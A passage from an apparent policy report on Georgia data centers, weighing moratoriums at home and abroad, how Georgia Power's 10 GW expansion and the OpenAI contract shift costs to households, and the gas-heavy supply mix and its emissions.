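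Savannah's pause is narrower than the one the chapter has called for. The council adopted it in late August 2026, and Mayor Van Johnson said the question was whether the city was ready for "the proposals that will come tomorrow", according to Magtoto's *Savannah puts data centers on ice* (2026). It covers projects of at least 10 MW and 200,000 square feet, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Savannah to vote on data center moratorium amid Georgia coast concerns* (2026). The City of Savannah explained in the ordinance that developers had shown interest in converting warehouses, and that the zoning code had no data center category and no noise or water limits for data centers. The pause lasts 155 days, according to Direct Message News' *Chatham County, Georgia just moved to freeze new large-scale data centers* (2026), so it should expire around the end of January 2027.

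### Whether projects moved next door

A county moratorium usually covers only unincorporated land, which lies outside city limits. Cities inside the county make their own zoning decisions, so developers can still build there during the moratorium.

Monroe County, between Atlanta and Macon, looks at first like a case of displacement. In August 2025 its commissioners unanimously refused to rezone 900 acres for a data center (Blankenship, 2025), and in December they adopted a moratorium. Two months later Forsyth, a city in the county, rezoned about 1,600 acres for a hyperscale campus against the advice of its planning board. The developers projected $224 million a year in tax revenue for the city, which has just under 5,000 people (Blankenship, 2026).

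But the moratorium did not push that project into the city. Forsyth had annexed the land in 2020 and 2021, according to city minutes, and the proposal was one of the reasons the county adopted its pause. Monroe County's experience shows that a local pause can fail to cover the main project it was meant to stop.

Bulloch County had the same mismatch. The Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026) reports that the commissioners extended their pause for six more months on December 1, 2026, for the unincorporated area only. Statesboro, the county seat, approved its August rezoning while the county's pause was in force.

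Neighboring governments can also close the gap by adopting similar pauses. Chatham County moved to match Savannah's 155-day pause about two weeks after the city acted, though Pooler and Garden City, two other cities in the county, would still need their own rules. Terrell County officials cited neighboring Lee County when they took up the subject. If enough neighbors follow, local pauses start to work like a regional one, except that they begin and end on different dates.

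### New York, Maine and Texas

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026, according to both McGuireWoods and Linklaters (2026). The order pauses state environmental permits only for data centers that "consume or can consume" at least 50 MW, and the state is to write permanent rules during the pause. Local zoning decisions can continue.

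The pause could last until July 2027, so it is too early to measure its effect on investment. In May 2026, data centers requesting nearly 12 GW were waiting to connect to New York's grid, and more than 8 GW of those requests had arrived in 2025. If many of them withdraw and reappear in Pennsylvania or Ohio, that will strengthen the case that the pause pushed projects to other states. Some would have withdrawn without a pause, though, because developers often request power in several places before choosing one.

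Maine's bill, LD 307, had a lower threshold of 20 MW and would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026, because of a single project already under way at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. According to the Rockefeller Institute, Mills supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted that site. A Georgia bill would face much more pressure for exemptions, because far more projects are under way in the state.

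Size thresholds also determine which data centers a pause covers. Marietta approved an 18 MW data center in 2026 that would have been too small to fall under New York's order or Maine's bill. The chapter's moratorium would cover a new data center of that size.

Texas took a different approach in August 2026, with an order on grid connections. Controlling connections can hold back a large campus even where a county cannot or does not want to deny it a building permit. Dublin has used this approach for longer, with mixed results.

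In *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* (2026), Melissa Birchard of the Georgetown Climate Center argues that moratoriums share obvious features but differ in their goals, and sorts them into three types. The Georgia call has a different goal from most of the pauses described here. New York and Savannah paused development to work out what their rules should be, while the chapter already has a list of guardrails and wants a moratorium to make the state adopt them. A pause for study succeeds once officials have their answers, even if they decide to change little, but the chapter's would succeed only if the guardrails pass.

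Lawmakers had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states by August 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The firm also reported that local bans and restrictions had blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects. The research group Data Center Watch published the same figure in 2025 for projects that met local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025, before most of Georgia's pauses existed. Most of that total was for delayed projects, so the figure should not be read as the cost of moratoriums.

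The nationwide halt that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have proposed in Congress would keep developers from moving projects to another state, but not from moving them abroad. It has little chance of becoming law while President Trump is in office. At a White House event in the summer of 2026, Trump said that any mayor or governor offered a big data center should want it.

### Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

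Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they were using about 7 percent of the country's electricity and land was scarce. In 2022 it began to lift the pause and replaced it with a competition in which companies had to show high energy efficiency and a benefit to the economy. The government chose four proposals totaling about 80 MW in 2023 and announced room for at least 300 MW more in 2024. Singapore could ration capacity this way because companies were eager to build there.

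Much of the growth went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Johor had about 10 MW of data center capacity in 2021. Three years later it had more than 1 GW built, under construction or planned, according to the market research firm DC Byte. By late 2024, Johor officials were rejecting nearly a third of applications, partly over water and power.

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told EirGrid, the national grid operator, to judge data centers' applications for grid connections by location and by whether the data centers could generate their own power or cut demand when supplies were tight. EirGrid then said it did not expect to connect new data centers around Dublin until about 2028. Data centers that already had contracts kept growing, and data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, according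 to the Central Statistics Office. Some developers without a grid connection applied to the gas network instead so that they could run their own generators.

Ireland took four years to reach a permanent policy, which its regulator adopted in December 2025. New data centers must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. After a transition period, they must also cover 80 percent of their annual use with new Irish renewable power. These requirements are close to what the Georgia chapter wants under its clean energy guardrail.

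Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer jointly paused new data centers in July 2019. About a year later, they replaced the pause with designated zones, efficiency standards and a cap on growth. In December 2021, the council of Zeewolde, a small town east of Amsterdam, approved a very large campus for Meta, the owner of Facebook. After a public outcry, the Dutch government temporarily barred new hyperscale sites across most of the country in February 2022, with exceptions for two areas in the north. It later made the restriction permanent. Meta dropped the Zeewolde project in 2022.

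None of the three places returned to its earlier rules. Their permanent limits probably affected investment more than the pauses did, because a developer can wait out a one-year halt but has to plan around a cap on growth.

### Does a pause only send investment elsewhere?

S&P Global reported that opponents of broad moratoriums argue such pauses create uncertainty, which leads developers to choose places with more predictable rules. The AI Now Institute also warns that a city or county moratorium may push data centers into an adjacent area with weaker protections, so it recommends statewide or regional pauses.

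A statewide pause would probably displace a smaller share of projects than a county pause would, because leaving Georgia is harder than changing counties. A developer shut out of one county can often move to another and keep the same state tax exemption, and perhaps the same utility. Leaving the state requires finding another utility with power to spare, which can take years. But Georgia would lose the investment from any projects that did leave.

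The AI Now Institute's reply therefore addresses the concern of a resident who fears that a campus refused by one county will move to the next. It does not address the concern of a business group worried about Georgia's economy, which would not see a move from one Georgia county to another as a loss. It also does not address the concern of the New Jersey Sierra Club for the people living wherever the campus ends up.

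Singapore's national pause seems to have sent investment across the border, but the country's small size makes it better evidence about county pauses than about state ones. Singapore covers about 280 square miles, less than the average Georgia county, so companies could move a few miles and still serve the same customers. Georgia is about 200 times larger. Its border areas could lose projects to Alabama or South Carolina in much the same way, but a company that wants to be near Atlanta's customers and fiber lines would have fewer good substitutes. Campuses that train AI models would be the most likely to leave because they depend less on being close to users.

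In Ireland, demand kept rising under the restrictions because so many projects already had contracts, and some developers looked for another energy source instead of moving to another country. Georgia also has many approved projects, so a moratorium adopted in 2027 might not visibly reduce construction for several years. During that time, supporters could wrongly take the continued construction as proof that a pause does no economic harm, and opponents could wrongly take it as proof that a pause does no good.

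All of these comparisons look at conditions before and after a pause, and other things changed at the same time. Johor had cheaper land and power than Singapore, and the AI boom that began in late 2022 would have brought it data centers in any case. Dublin's grid was already short of capacity, so some projects would have waited even without a new policy. Places also tend to adopt a pause just after a surge of proposals, when a slowdown may be coming anyway.

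Announced projects are also a poor measure of displacement. A company may consider five counties for one campus. If a pause rules out one, a tally of blocked investment can include a loss even though the company builds the same campus on the same schedule in another county. A fairer test would compare Georgia counties that paused with similar counties that did not, tracking the megawatts built in each and where the rejected developers went. A large campus takes years to build, so that comparison will not be possible until near the end of the decade.

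## Who pays for the power supply that data centers need

Households and small businesses can end up paying, through their bills, for a plant that Georgia Power built for data centers. The chapter wants a guarantee that this will never happen. Georgia Power promises that data centers will pay enough to lower everyone else's bills. Whether bills rise or fall depends on how regulators divide the costs, how many of the expected data centers open, and how long they stay.

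### How a power plant gets onto the bill

Georgia Power cannot build a large plant until the PSC finds that customers will need the power and certifies the plant. Once the plant is running, customers repay part of the construction cost each year (depreciation), pay investors a return on the part not yet repaid, and cover taxes and upkeep. The sum of these costs across the whole company is its revenue requirement. Newsome, Hayet and Wellborn (2025), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, put it at about $7.5 billion for 2024, excluding fuel. The three testified for the PSC's advocacy staff, who argue for the public interest in cases before the elected commissioners.

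In a rate case, the PSC sets the revenue requirement and divides it among the rate classes. Customers pay for fuel through a separate charge.

### Three ways the cost can shift

The first way is through how costs are divided among rate classes. Georgia charges each class for power plants according to its share of demand during the peak hour of each month. This method can shift costs among classes when new plants are more expensive than old ones, even though it seems fair.

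Suppose households account for half of a 10,000 MW peak, the existing plants cost $1 billion a year, and customers split that cost according to their share of the peak. Households pay $500 million. Data centers then add 5,000 MW of demand, and the plants to serve them cost another $1 billion a year, twice as much per megawatt as the old ones. Households now account for only a third of the peak, but they pay a third of $2 billion, or $667 million. That is $167 million more for the same amount of power. The data centers also pay $667 million, although the plants built to serve them cost $1 billion.

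A separate rate class would make this gap visible but not close it, because the PSC would still have to assign the cost of the new plants to the data centers. If the new plants cost less per megawatt than the old ones, households would instead pay less than before.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy warned in their August letter objecting to the OpenAI contract that households could pay roughly half the cost of new plants under the current method (NRDC, 2026).

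Costs can also shift to other customers if Georgia Power builds plants for data centers that never open. The company cannot bill a customer that never signed a contract, so it will ask the PSC to let it collect the money from its existing customers.

The third way is through contracts that end before the plant wears out. Suppose a utility recovers the cost of a $2 billion plant evenly over 40 years, or $50 million a year before any return to investors. A data center with a 15-year contract would pay $750 million, and $1.25 billion would still be unpaid when it left. Other customers would owe that money unless a new customer bought the power. The utility could recover the full cost in 15 years by charging the data center about $133 million a year, so the risk to other customers depends on the annual payment as well as the contract's length.

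Newsome and colleagues warned that data centers could also raise fuel costs for all customers, because their round-the-clock demand could make Georgia Power run its less efficient turbines more often.

### The 10 GW approval

On December 19, 2025, the Georgia Public Service Commission voted 5–0 to certify 9,885 MW of new capacity, a mix of gas, batteries and some solar. Its *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity* covers 15 projects that Georgia Power will own and 11 contracts to buy power from others. Eighty percent of the capacity, about 7,900 MW, is meant for data centers and other new large customers.

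By September 2025, Georgia Power expected its summer peak demand to grow by 56 percent between 2025 and 2031. Less than four years earlier, its long-term plan had identified no significant growth from data centers. The PSC's staff did not believe this forecast. Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, found that large projects kept arriving later and smaller than the company had forecast, and that some dropped out.

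They also found that contracts under the PSC's new rules for large customers backed only about 1,900 MW of the request. Most of the other signed contracts dated from 2023 and 2024, and the customers who signed them could leave without a penalty. The rest of the new capacity was for companies that had signed nothing.

In November 2025, the staff therefore recommended certifying 3,125 MW, less than a third of the request. They would have approved another 4,298 MW only as Georgia Power signed more contracts, and rejected the rest. The Georgia Public Service Commission (2025) later published the staff's cost estimates, which Georgia Power had at first treated as a trade secret.

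| Plan | New capacity | Added fixed costs in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's main recommendation, based on signed contracts | 3,125 MW | $760 million |
| Staff's alternative, with more growth | 5,091 MW | $1.6 billion |
| Georgia Power's request, which the PSC approved | 9,885 MW | $3.4 billion |

The $3.4 billion equals 45 percent of Georgia Power's revenue requirement for 2024. Newsome and colleagues divided it by the electricity that the company expected to need in 2031 and got about $20 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. They presented this as the cost of the new plants before counting what data centers would pay, and warned of significant harm if that revenue never came. In the Sierra Club's *Georgia PSC Refuses to Reconsider Data Center Energy Plan* (2026), a chapter organizer used the estimate to predict that Georgia Power "will make our bills go up by about $20 a month",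 a prediction that the staff's testimony does not support.

Opponents also often quote the staff's estimate of $50–60 billion. In the Sierra Club's *Data center’s inflated economic impact highlights the need for transparency* (2026), the chapter gave it as the plan's cost to Georgia Power customers. This is accurate but easy to misread, because those customers include the data centers, which are supposed to pay much of the bill, and because the total covers decades. The staff assumed that batteries would last 20 years, solar panels 35 and gas plants 45. The total includes investors' returns as well as the $20 billion that Georgia Power would invest.

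The whole cost is probably more than $50–60 billion, because that figure leaves out the 11 power purchase contracts, new transmission lines for large customers, and long-term commitments to pay for pipeline space. But the figure does not show how much of the cost will shift to other customers.

### What protects other customers, and for how long

On December 10, 2025, the PSC staff agreed to support all of the capacity, four weeks after recommending less than a third of it. In return, Georgia Power accepted part of the risk that data centers would not come. The company must file its next rate case so that revenue from large customers puts at least $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household bill in 2029, 2030 and 2031. The calculation must assume a minimum amount of revenue from those customers, even if they pay less. Robert Trokey, who directs the PSC's electric section,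 testified that this met the staff's main concern.

The public version of the *Stipulation*, the agreement between the Georgia Public Service Commission's staff and Georgia Power, leaves out the minimum revenue figures, so outsiders cannot check how much risk the company took on.

A household's bill could also rise despite the full $8.50 of downward pressure, because of storm repairs, fuel or other investments. The minimum revenue excludes fuel, so higher fuel costs could cancel out the benefit without breaking the agreement.

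The bigger weakness is that the revenue guarantee ends after 2031. Four of the five new gas units are due to start running in November 2029 and the fifth a year later, so the guarantee will cover about two of the 45 years that the first four should last. Once it ends, other customers will depend on the individual contracts and on future commissioners.

A freeze on base rates, the part of the bill that pays for plants and power lines, protects customers from most increases until the end of 2028. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Granting Joint Petition of Georgia Power Company* (2025) extended the existing rate plan by three years and replaced a 2025 rate case, in which outsiders could have examined how the company divides its costs. NRDC complained in *Georgia PSC Vote Keeps Public in the Dark About Energy Rates* that the cost of serving data centers would stay secret until 2028.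 By then, Georgia Power will have signed many of the contracts and started building many of the plants.

Overall rates fell slightly in 2026 under a separate agreement, but that cut is little indication of who will pay for plants that open in 2029. Krugman (2026), in *Georgia Power Rates Dip, But the Savings Aren’t Likely to Last*, reported that the company's filings showed how data center costs could still reach consumers.

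Georgia Public Service Commission chairman Jason Shaw said that data centers or Georgia Power would pay for the new infrastructure and that "Existing customers will not" (*Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure*, 2025). This fairly describes the agreement's aim through 2031, but the agreement does not guarantee it for the life of the plants.

The PSC also said it would have "ample time to alter or reverse certification" if the contracts did not come. Trokey and colleagues had been much less confident a month earlier. Their lawyers had told them that once the PSC certifies a plant, it generally cannot stop the company from recovering the certified cost just because customers turn out not to need it. Any reversal would have to come before Georgia Power had spent much of the money.

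In February 2026 the PSC refused opponents' request to reconsider its December decision, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia regulators won't revisit approval of new power plants for data centers* (2026). The PSC's staff had urged it to refuse, and Georgia Power had called the motion an attempt to get a "second bite at the apple". Commissioners Johnson and Hubbard, who had joined the PSC after the December vote, voted to reconsider. The Sierra Club and other environmental and faith groups filed a further challenge to the approval on March 25 (Sierra Club, 2026).

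### The OpenAI contract

The contract to supply power to OpenAI's campus in Effingham County was the biggest test yet of the PSC's rules for large customers. Georgia Power filed it in July 2026, and the PSC staff had 30 days to object. The staff was ready to object, but the day before the deadline the company agreed to restart the review period, as The Current's *The Tide* (2026) reported. On August 26, about an hour before the new deadline, the staff and the company filed a joint statement approving the contract with added protections for other customers.

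Some of the protections apply if OpenAI leaves early. Environmental and consumer groups called the agreement a step in the right direction but wanted regulators to do more, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center near Savannah is approved* (2026). The staff's threat to object evidently gave them bargaining power. But the public cannot judge what they won, because Haswell (2026), in *Executed Large Load Contract Filing*, submitted the whole 3,210 MW contract as a trade secret on Georgia Power's behalf.

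After the approval, Georgia Power raised its savings forecast for a typical household from $8.50 to $15 a month, starting in 2029. It expects large customers to save everyone else about $950 million a year, according to Modern Power Systems. Chief executive Kim Greene said the company had "committed" to the earlier household figure, which comes to $102 a year, but that the new figure of $180 a year was "expected", according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*.

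New contracts have made it less likely that the plants will stand idle. Georgia Power's *PSC approves savings for customers and energy demands* reports more than 3 GW of new customer contracts, and a contract with OpenAI brings the total above 6 GW. This is more than three-quarters of the capacity meant for large customers, although data centers take years to reach their full demand. But about half of the contracted power is for OpenAI, so its finances matter a great deal to Georgia Power's other customers.

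### The chapter's demands and the existing rules

Rules the PSC adopted in January 2025 partly meet two of the chapter's demands, full cost of service and a large load tariff. They apply to new Georgia Power customers that need at least 100 MW on one site or adjoining sites, so a developer cannot avoid them by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

According to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers* (2025), the rules let Georgia Power sign contracts of up to 15 years, instead of the usual five, and charge customers for the power plants and lines needed to serve them. The company must use these terms to protect existing customers from "any of the costs" of adding new ones.

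The main tool is a minimum bill. Each month the customer pays the normal rate or the minimum, whichever is higher. A customer that leaves early owes the minimum for every month left in the contract. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company’s Revision to Rules and Regulations* (2025) lets the PSC raise the normal rate later, but not the minimum in a signed contract. If a power plant costs more than expected and the data center has already left, Georgia Power cannot charge the data center for the difference.

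When the PSC approved this system in April 2025, the staff could not reproduce Georgia Power's calculation of the minimum. They called the approach reasonable in concept but said they would have to see the actual amounts. The process also favors approval, because a contract takes effect unless the staff object within 30 days. Even if they object, it takes effect unless the commissioners act within another 30 days.

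| The chapter's demand | What exists for Georgia Power customers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost of service, with nothing passed to other customers at any time | Minimum bills and exit charges for new customers of 100 MW or more; guaranteed minimum revenue for 2029–2031 | A calculation the public can check; the same protections in the 2023–2024 contracts; guaranteed revenue after 2031 |
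| A large load tariff | Special terms in ten revised tariffs, plus a separate contract for each customer | Standard, public terms that apply to every large customer |
| A separate rate class | No class for data centers alone | A PSC decision or a law creating one, and a rule for assigning the cost of new plants to it |

None of this covers a 90 MW data center, or one that buys power from an electric cooperative or a city utility. Oglethorpe Power, which supplies many of Georgia's cooperatives, plans to build two gas units of its own for more than $3 billion, and the PSC will not decide who pays for them.

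The chapter's claim that the PSC has failed to pass "any meaningful regulation" is unfair. The chapter itself signed the August 2026 letter praising the PSC and Georgia Power for rules that "established certain protections for existing customers". An expert witness for the same groups had testified that the rules could provide meaningful safeguards if Georgia Power applied them diligently. A stronger criticism would be that the rules leave too much to Georgia Power's discretion and hide the results. The chapter's criticism of the legislature is fairer, since lawmakers passed no law on who pays.

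In NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power* (2026), the three groups proposed more specific fixes: a standard tariff class, public contract terms, and a vote by the commissioners on any contract above 500 MW or involving more than $1 billion of infrastructure. The PSC could do all of this without a moratorium.

### A pledge, a rule or a law

The Sierra Club objected that the technology companies' March 2026 pledge on power prices did not call on states to adopt firm rules or protect customers from swings in the price of gas. Jeremy Fisher, an adviser to the national organization, called it "a pinky promise, nothing more". Companies may keep the pledge, but because it is voluntary, a Georgia household could not rely on it in a rate case.

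A PSC rule has legal force, but a later majority of three commissioners can tighten or loosen it. Three of the five commissioners will be Democrats from January 2027, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026). They could help the chapter by tightening the rules without waiting for the legislature.

A statute would bind future commissioners until the legislature changed it, and customers could ask a court to enforce it. The statute could also cover the cooperatives and city utilities, depending on how lawmakers defined a utility. But a badly written formula would be hard to correct.

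Georgia lawmakers considered two such bills in 2026. SB 34, from Republican senator Chuck Hufstetler, would have barred utilities from putting certain costs of serving data centers into general rates. A strict version of the bill would make the data centers in the illustration above pay the full $1 billion for their plants and leave households paying $500 million.

HB 1063 would have required every new contract with a data center of 100 MW or more to include terms protecting other customers, such as a minimum bill, a longer commitment, and payments if the data center defaulted or left. The PSC would have checked that utilities complied. BillTrack50's *GA HB1063* (2026) lists six sponsors, all Republicans, including House Speaker Jon Burns.

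HB 1063 would mostly have put the PSC's existing rules into law, while SB 34 would have limited how the PSC could divide costs. According to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Next Chapter of Data Center Policy in Georgia*, the PSC said it agreed with SB 34 "philosophically", but its director of utilities, Tom Bond, warned senators that limiting future commissioners' flexibility was "risky". Georgia Power also argued that new legal requirements would duplicate the existing rules.

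Georgia Power was neutral on HB 1063 when a House committee took it up, which suggests that it did not expect the bill to change much. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, supported the bill's aim but wanted it to cover all large customers. Amy Sharma of Science for Georgia, a nonprofit policy group, welcomed the bill but said it would work only if Georgia Power's forecasts were right for the next 45 years, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Georgia lawmakers greenlight data center bill*. If the company built plants for customers that never came, the bill would have no contracts to strengthen.

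HB 1063 passed the House, but neither bill became law. Hufstetler called the proposal to write the PSC's rules into law "extremely weak" and joined Democrats in trying to force stronger language through the Senate. Republican leaders stopped them by adjourning for the day, according to Newsday (2026). Some of the lawmakers who most wanted to protect households opposed the version with the best chance of passing. The chapter could face the same choice between stronger language and a better chance of passage in 2027, when both bills would have to start again.

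### Do data centers raise other people's bills?

Research from elsewhere shows that large customers can raise or lower bills. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared electricity prices and demand across US states from 2019 to 2024. States where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. On average, a 10 percent increase in demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, a difference of about $6 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours monthly.

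This supports Georgia Power's argument that new customers help pay for the existing system. But the study looked at past growth, and utilities could serve some of it with plants and power lines they already had. Georgia Power now has to build almost 10 GW, much of it at high prices. Newsome and colleagues were concerned that the company's gas units might cost more than similar projects elsewhere.

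Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its legislature's research agency published a detailed study in December 2024. The agency examined what each group of customers cost the power system and modeled how the grid would have to grow. Data centers were paying their full cost at the time, but the agency estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month, adjusted for inflation, to a typical household bill by 2040 because the state would need so many new plants and power lines. Virginia is probably the better guide for Georgia because the study covered extensive future construction.

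The highest estimates come from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Its independent market monitor recalculated the 2025–2026 capacity auction, in which utilities pay for plants to be available, as if there were no data centers, and found that data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost. Georgia has no such auction, so data centers there cannot raise bills in the same way, and their effect depends much more on decisions by the PSC.

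No study of this kind can yet settle the question for Georgia, because the plants are not running, the largest contract is secret, and the PSC will not examine how costs are divided in a full rate case until 2028.

### Large load tariffs in other states

Other states publish many of the terms that Georgia Power keeps in private contracts. NRDC collected examples in its letter on the OpenAI deal, though some of them were still proposals:

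- **Contract length:** At least six tariffs require 15 years or more. NRDC and its partners wanted at least 20 years for OpenAI.
- **Minimum bills:** Customers usually pay for 75 to 100 percent of the power capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Appalachian Power and several other utilities set the figure at 80 percent.
- **Collateral:** Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, requires $1.5 million per megawatt, with a reduction of up to 70 percent for customers with good credit.
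- **Smaller commitments:** Appalachian Power lets a customer cut its reserved capacity by 20 percent in the eighth year if it gives 42 months' notice. Some utilities allow no reduction at all.

At Dominion's rate, a campus the size of OpenAI's would have to put up $4.8 billion, or at least $1.4 billion with the full credit reduction. Georgia Power may have obtained as much from OpenAI, or far less, and anyone could check if the terms were set in a public tariff.

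Collateral matters because a company that promises to pay may later sell its stake or leave. In Louisiana, Meta won approval for three gas plants partly by guaranteeing that other customers would not pay for them. According to NRDC, Meta sold 80 percent of its ownership in the data center the same day, under terms that could let it leave in as little as four years.

Virginia has also created the kind of separate rate class that the Georgia chapter wants. In November 2025, its regulators approved one that starts in 2027 and covers Dominion customers that need at least 25 MW, a quarter of Georgia's threshold.

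These tariffs are too new to show whether they will protect households if a large customer fails, but some evidence already suggests that they discourage speculative requests. AEP Ohio, a utility serving Columbus and other parts of the state, stopped signing contracts with new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023 because its power lines could not serve them all. It ended the pause after regulators approved a data center tariff in July 2025. Once developers had to make a financial commitment, their requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

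## Clean energy and flexible power use

The chapter wants clean energy, efficiency and flexible demand to cover all growth in data centers' power use, with no fossil fuels. But gas accounts for almost three-fifths of the capacity that the PSC approved for Georgia Power in December 2025, and the company is keeping a coal unit open longer to help meet the new demand.

### What Georgia Power is building and keeping open

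The table groups the 26 projects and contracts in the Georgia Public Service Commission's December order.

| Source | Capacity | Due to start |
|---|---|---|
| Five new gas units at Plants Bowen, Wansley and McIntosh | 3,692 MW | November 2029 to November 2030 |
| Power bought from other companies' gas plants | 2,125 MW | June 2028 to December 2030 |
| Batteries, owned or under contract | 3,669 MW | November 2027 to November 2030 |
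| Solar farms with batteries | 350 MW | November 2028 |
| One more year of purchases from Mississippi Power | 50 MW | January 2029 |

Perkins Coie's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power’s Major Generation Expansion* puts gas at about two-thirds of the new capacity, but the capacities in the order give 59 percent. Batteries, which make up most of the rest, generate no electricity and will often charge from gas or coal plants, so the two solar farms are the only new source of clean energy in the expansion.

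Five months earlier, the PSC had approved Georgia Power's long-term resource plan. The settlement behind the plan lets the company run Unit 3 of Plant Scherer and five units at Plant Gaston beyond 2028. Power Magazine lists 648 MW of coal at Scherer and 566 MW of oil and gas at Gaston. In its December order, the PSC credited the two extensions with only about 928 MW of winter capacity, through 2034.

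The plan also included upgrades to existing plants. Power Peak Digest's *Georgia Power submits 2025 integrated resource plan* lists upgrades of 268 MW at the McIntosh gas plant and 112 MW at the Vogtle and Hatch nuclear plants. The PSC approved the work at McIntosh and Vogtle but put off a decision on Hatch.

The chapter is therefore right that data centers have become a justification for gas and coal. Utility Dive also reported that the plan kept coal plants online to serve expected data center demand. But the chapter overstates the growth when it writes on its data center page that Georgia Power estimates the state's electricity demand will triple in ten years. In the forecast the PSC cited in December, Georgia Power's winter peak rises by 58 percent in seven years, from 16,236 MW to 25,590 MW.

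Georgia Power is also buying more solar power. The plan allows up to 4,000 MW of large renewable projects, but 3,000 MW of that is only for customers who subscribe. The PSC approved contracts for 1,068 MW of solar in September 2025, according to Georgia Power (2025). It approved contracts for another 1,137 MW a year later, Pattanaik reported in *Georgia Power gets approval for 1.14GW of new solar agreements* (2026).

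The next large decision is due in mid-2027, when Georgia Power planned to bring the winning projects from a new round of bidding to the PSC. In April 2026, Georgia Power (2026) asked to seek bids for another 2,000 to 6,000 MW that it could call on when needed in 2032 and 2033. Gas plants, batteries, and batteries paired with renewables could all compete. By April 2026, 32 large customers had committed to 15,600 MW, a total that includes requests for service as well as signed contracts. The commission's incoming Democratic majority is already targeting the gas expansion, according to Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas*.

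### How much carbon dioxide the new supply would emit

The PSC's order contains no emissions forecast, but a modern gas plant of this type emits about 0.37 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Running at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, the five new units would emit roughly 7 to 10 million metric tons a year, about as much as 2 million cars.

Scherer's coal unit is less than a fifth of their combined size, but coal emits more than twice as much per megawatt-hour. At half capacity, the unit would add nearly 3 million tons a year.

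These figures leave out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. But they overstate the net increase to the extent that the new gas units replace older, dirtier plants. That could happen if fewer data centers open than Georgia Power expects.

### The case for gas

Georgia Power's case rests mainly on reliability. Greene (2026), in *Data centers raise electric prices and lower reliability, but not in Georgia*, credits a system that lets the company plan 20 years ahead. Cold winter mornings are the hardest hours to plan for because homes need heat before sunrise, when solar panels produce nothing. The company therefore plans to have 26 percent more capacity than its forecast peak in winter, compared with 20 percent in summer.

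Batteries can cover a short morning peak, but data centers run all night, which leaves less spare power for recharging. A cold spell of several days could also drain batteries that hold only four hours of power. A gas plant can run as long as it has fuel, but cold can disrupt it too. In December 2022, frozen equipment and fuel problems at gas and coal plants contributed to rolling blackouts in Tennessee and the Carolinas.

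Speed is a weaker argument for new gas plants. Georgia Power's first new batteries are due less than two years after the PSC's approval, while its first new gas units will take almost four. Gas turbine manufacturers also have long waiting lists. Speed is a better argument for keeping Scherer and Gaston open, since those plants already exist.

In its statement on the March 2026 pledge, the chapter called clean energy the "lowest cost, lowest risk pathway" for meeting data center demand (Sierra Club). Clean energy often does cost less per megawatt-hour. In its 2025 comparison of US power costs before subsidies, the investment bank Lazard put large solar farms at $38 to $78 per megawatt-hour and efficient gas plants at $48 to $109. But a megawatt-hour at noon in May is worth less to Georgia Power than one at 7 a.m. in January. Solar with storage, which is closer to what a data center needs,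 ranged from $50 to $131.

Georgia Power selected its gas plants through competitive bidding, but the result is weak evidence that gas was the cheapest choice because the company had few eligible bids to choose from. Bidders submitted 54 proposals, and Georgia Power ranked the eligible ones by cost, with the PSC's staff and an independent evaluator overseeing the process. The company wanted about 8,500 MW, received 10,160 MW of bids that met its requirements, and chose 7,999 MW.

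The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy and the Sierra Club also argued that new gas plants could lock in emissions for decades, according to Perkins Coie. If the plants last 45 years, as the PSC's staff assumed, the first units would still be running in 2074. Customers will bear the risk of high gas prices over that time.

### Matching power by the year or by the hour

The chapter wants clean energy to "meet" data center growth but does not say over what period. The period would greatly affect what Georgia would have to build.

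Many technology companies pay for as much clean electricity as they consume over a year, regardless of when it is produced. A 1,000 MW campus running constantly at full power uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. A Georgia solar farm produces about a quarter of its maximum output on average, so matching the campus's annual use would take about 4,000 MW of solar panels. At midday the panels would send about 3,000 MW to other customers, and at night the campus would run on gas, coal and nuclear power from the grid.

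Yearly matching would take up to 31,600 MW of solar for the roughly 7,900 MW that the PSC approved for large customers, almost eight times as much solar as the 2025 plan allows. The real figure would be lower because some of the capacity is held in reserve and data centers rarely run at full power all year.

Hourly matching requires clean power at the time the data center uses it. In late December, Georgia has about 14 hours of darkness, so the same 1,000 MW campus would need 14,000 megawatt-hours from storage to get through one night. If all the batteries in the PSC's order can supply full power for four hours, as some can, they could store about 14,700 megawatt-hours. Together they could power that one campus overnight, but only if they started full and no other customer needed them.

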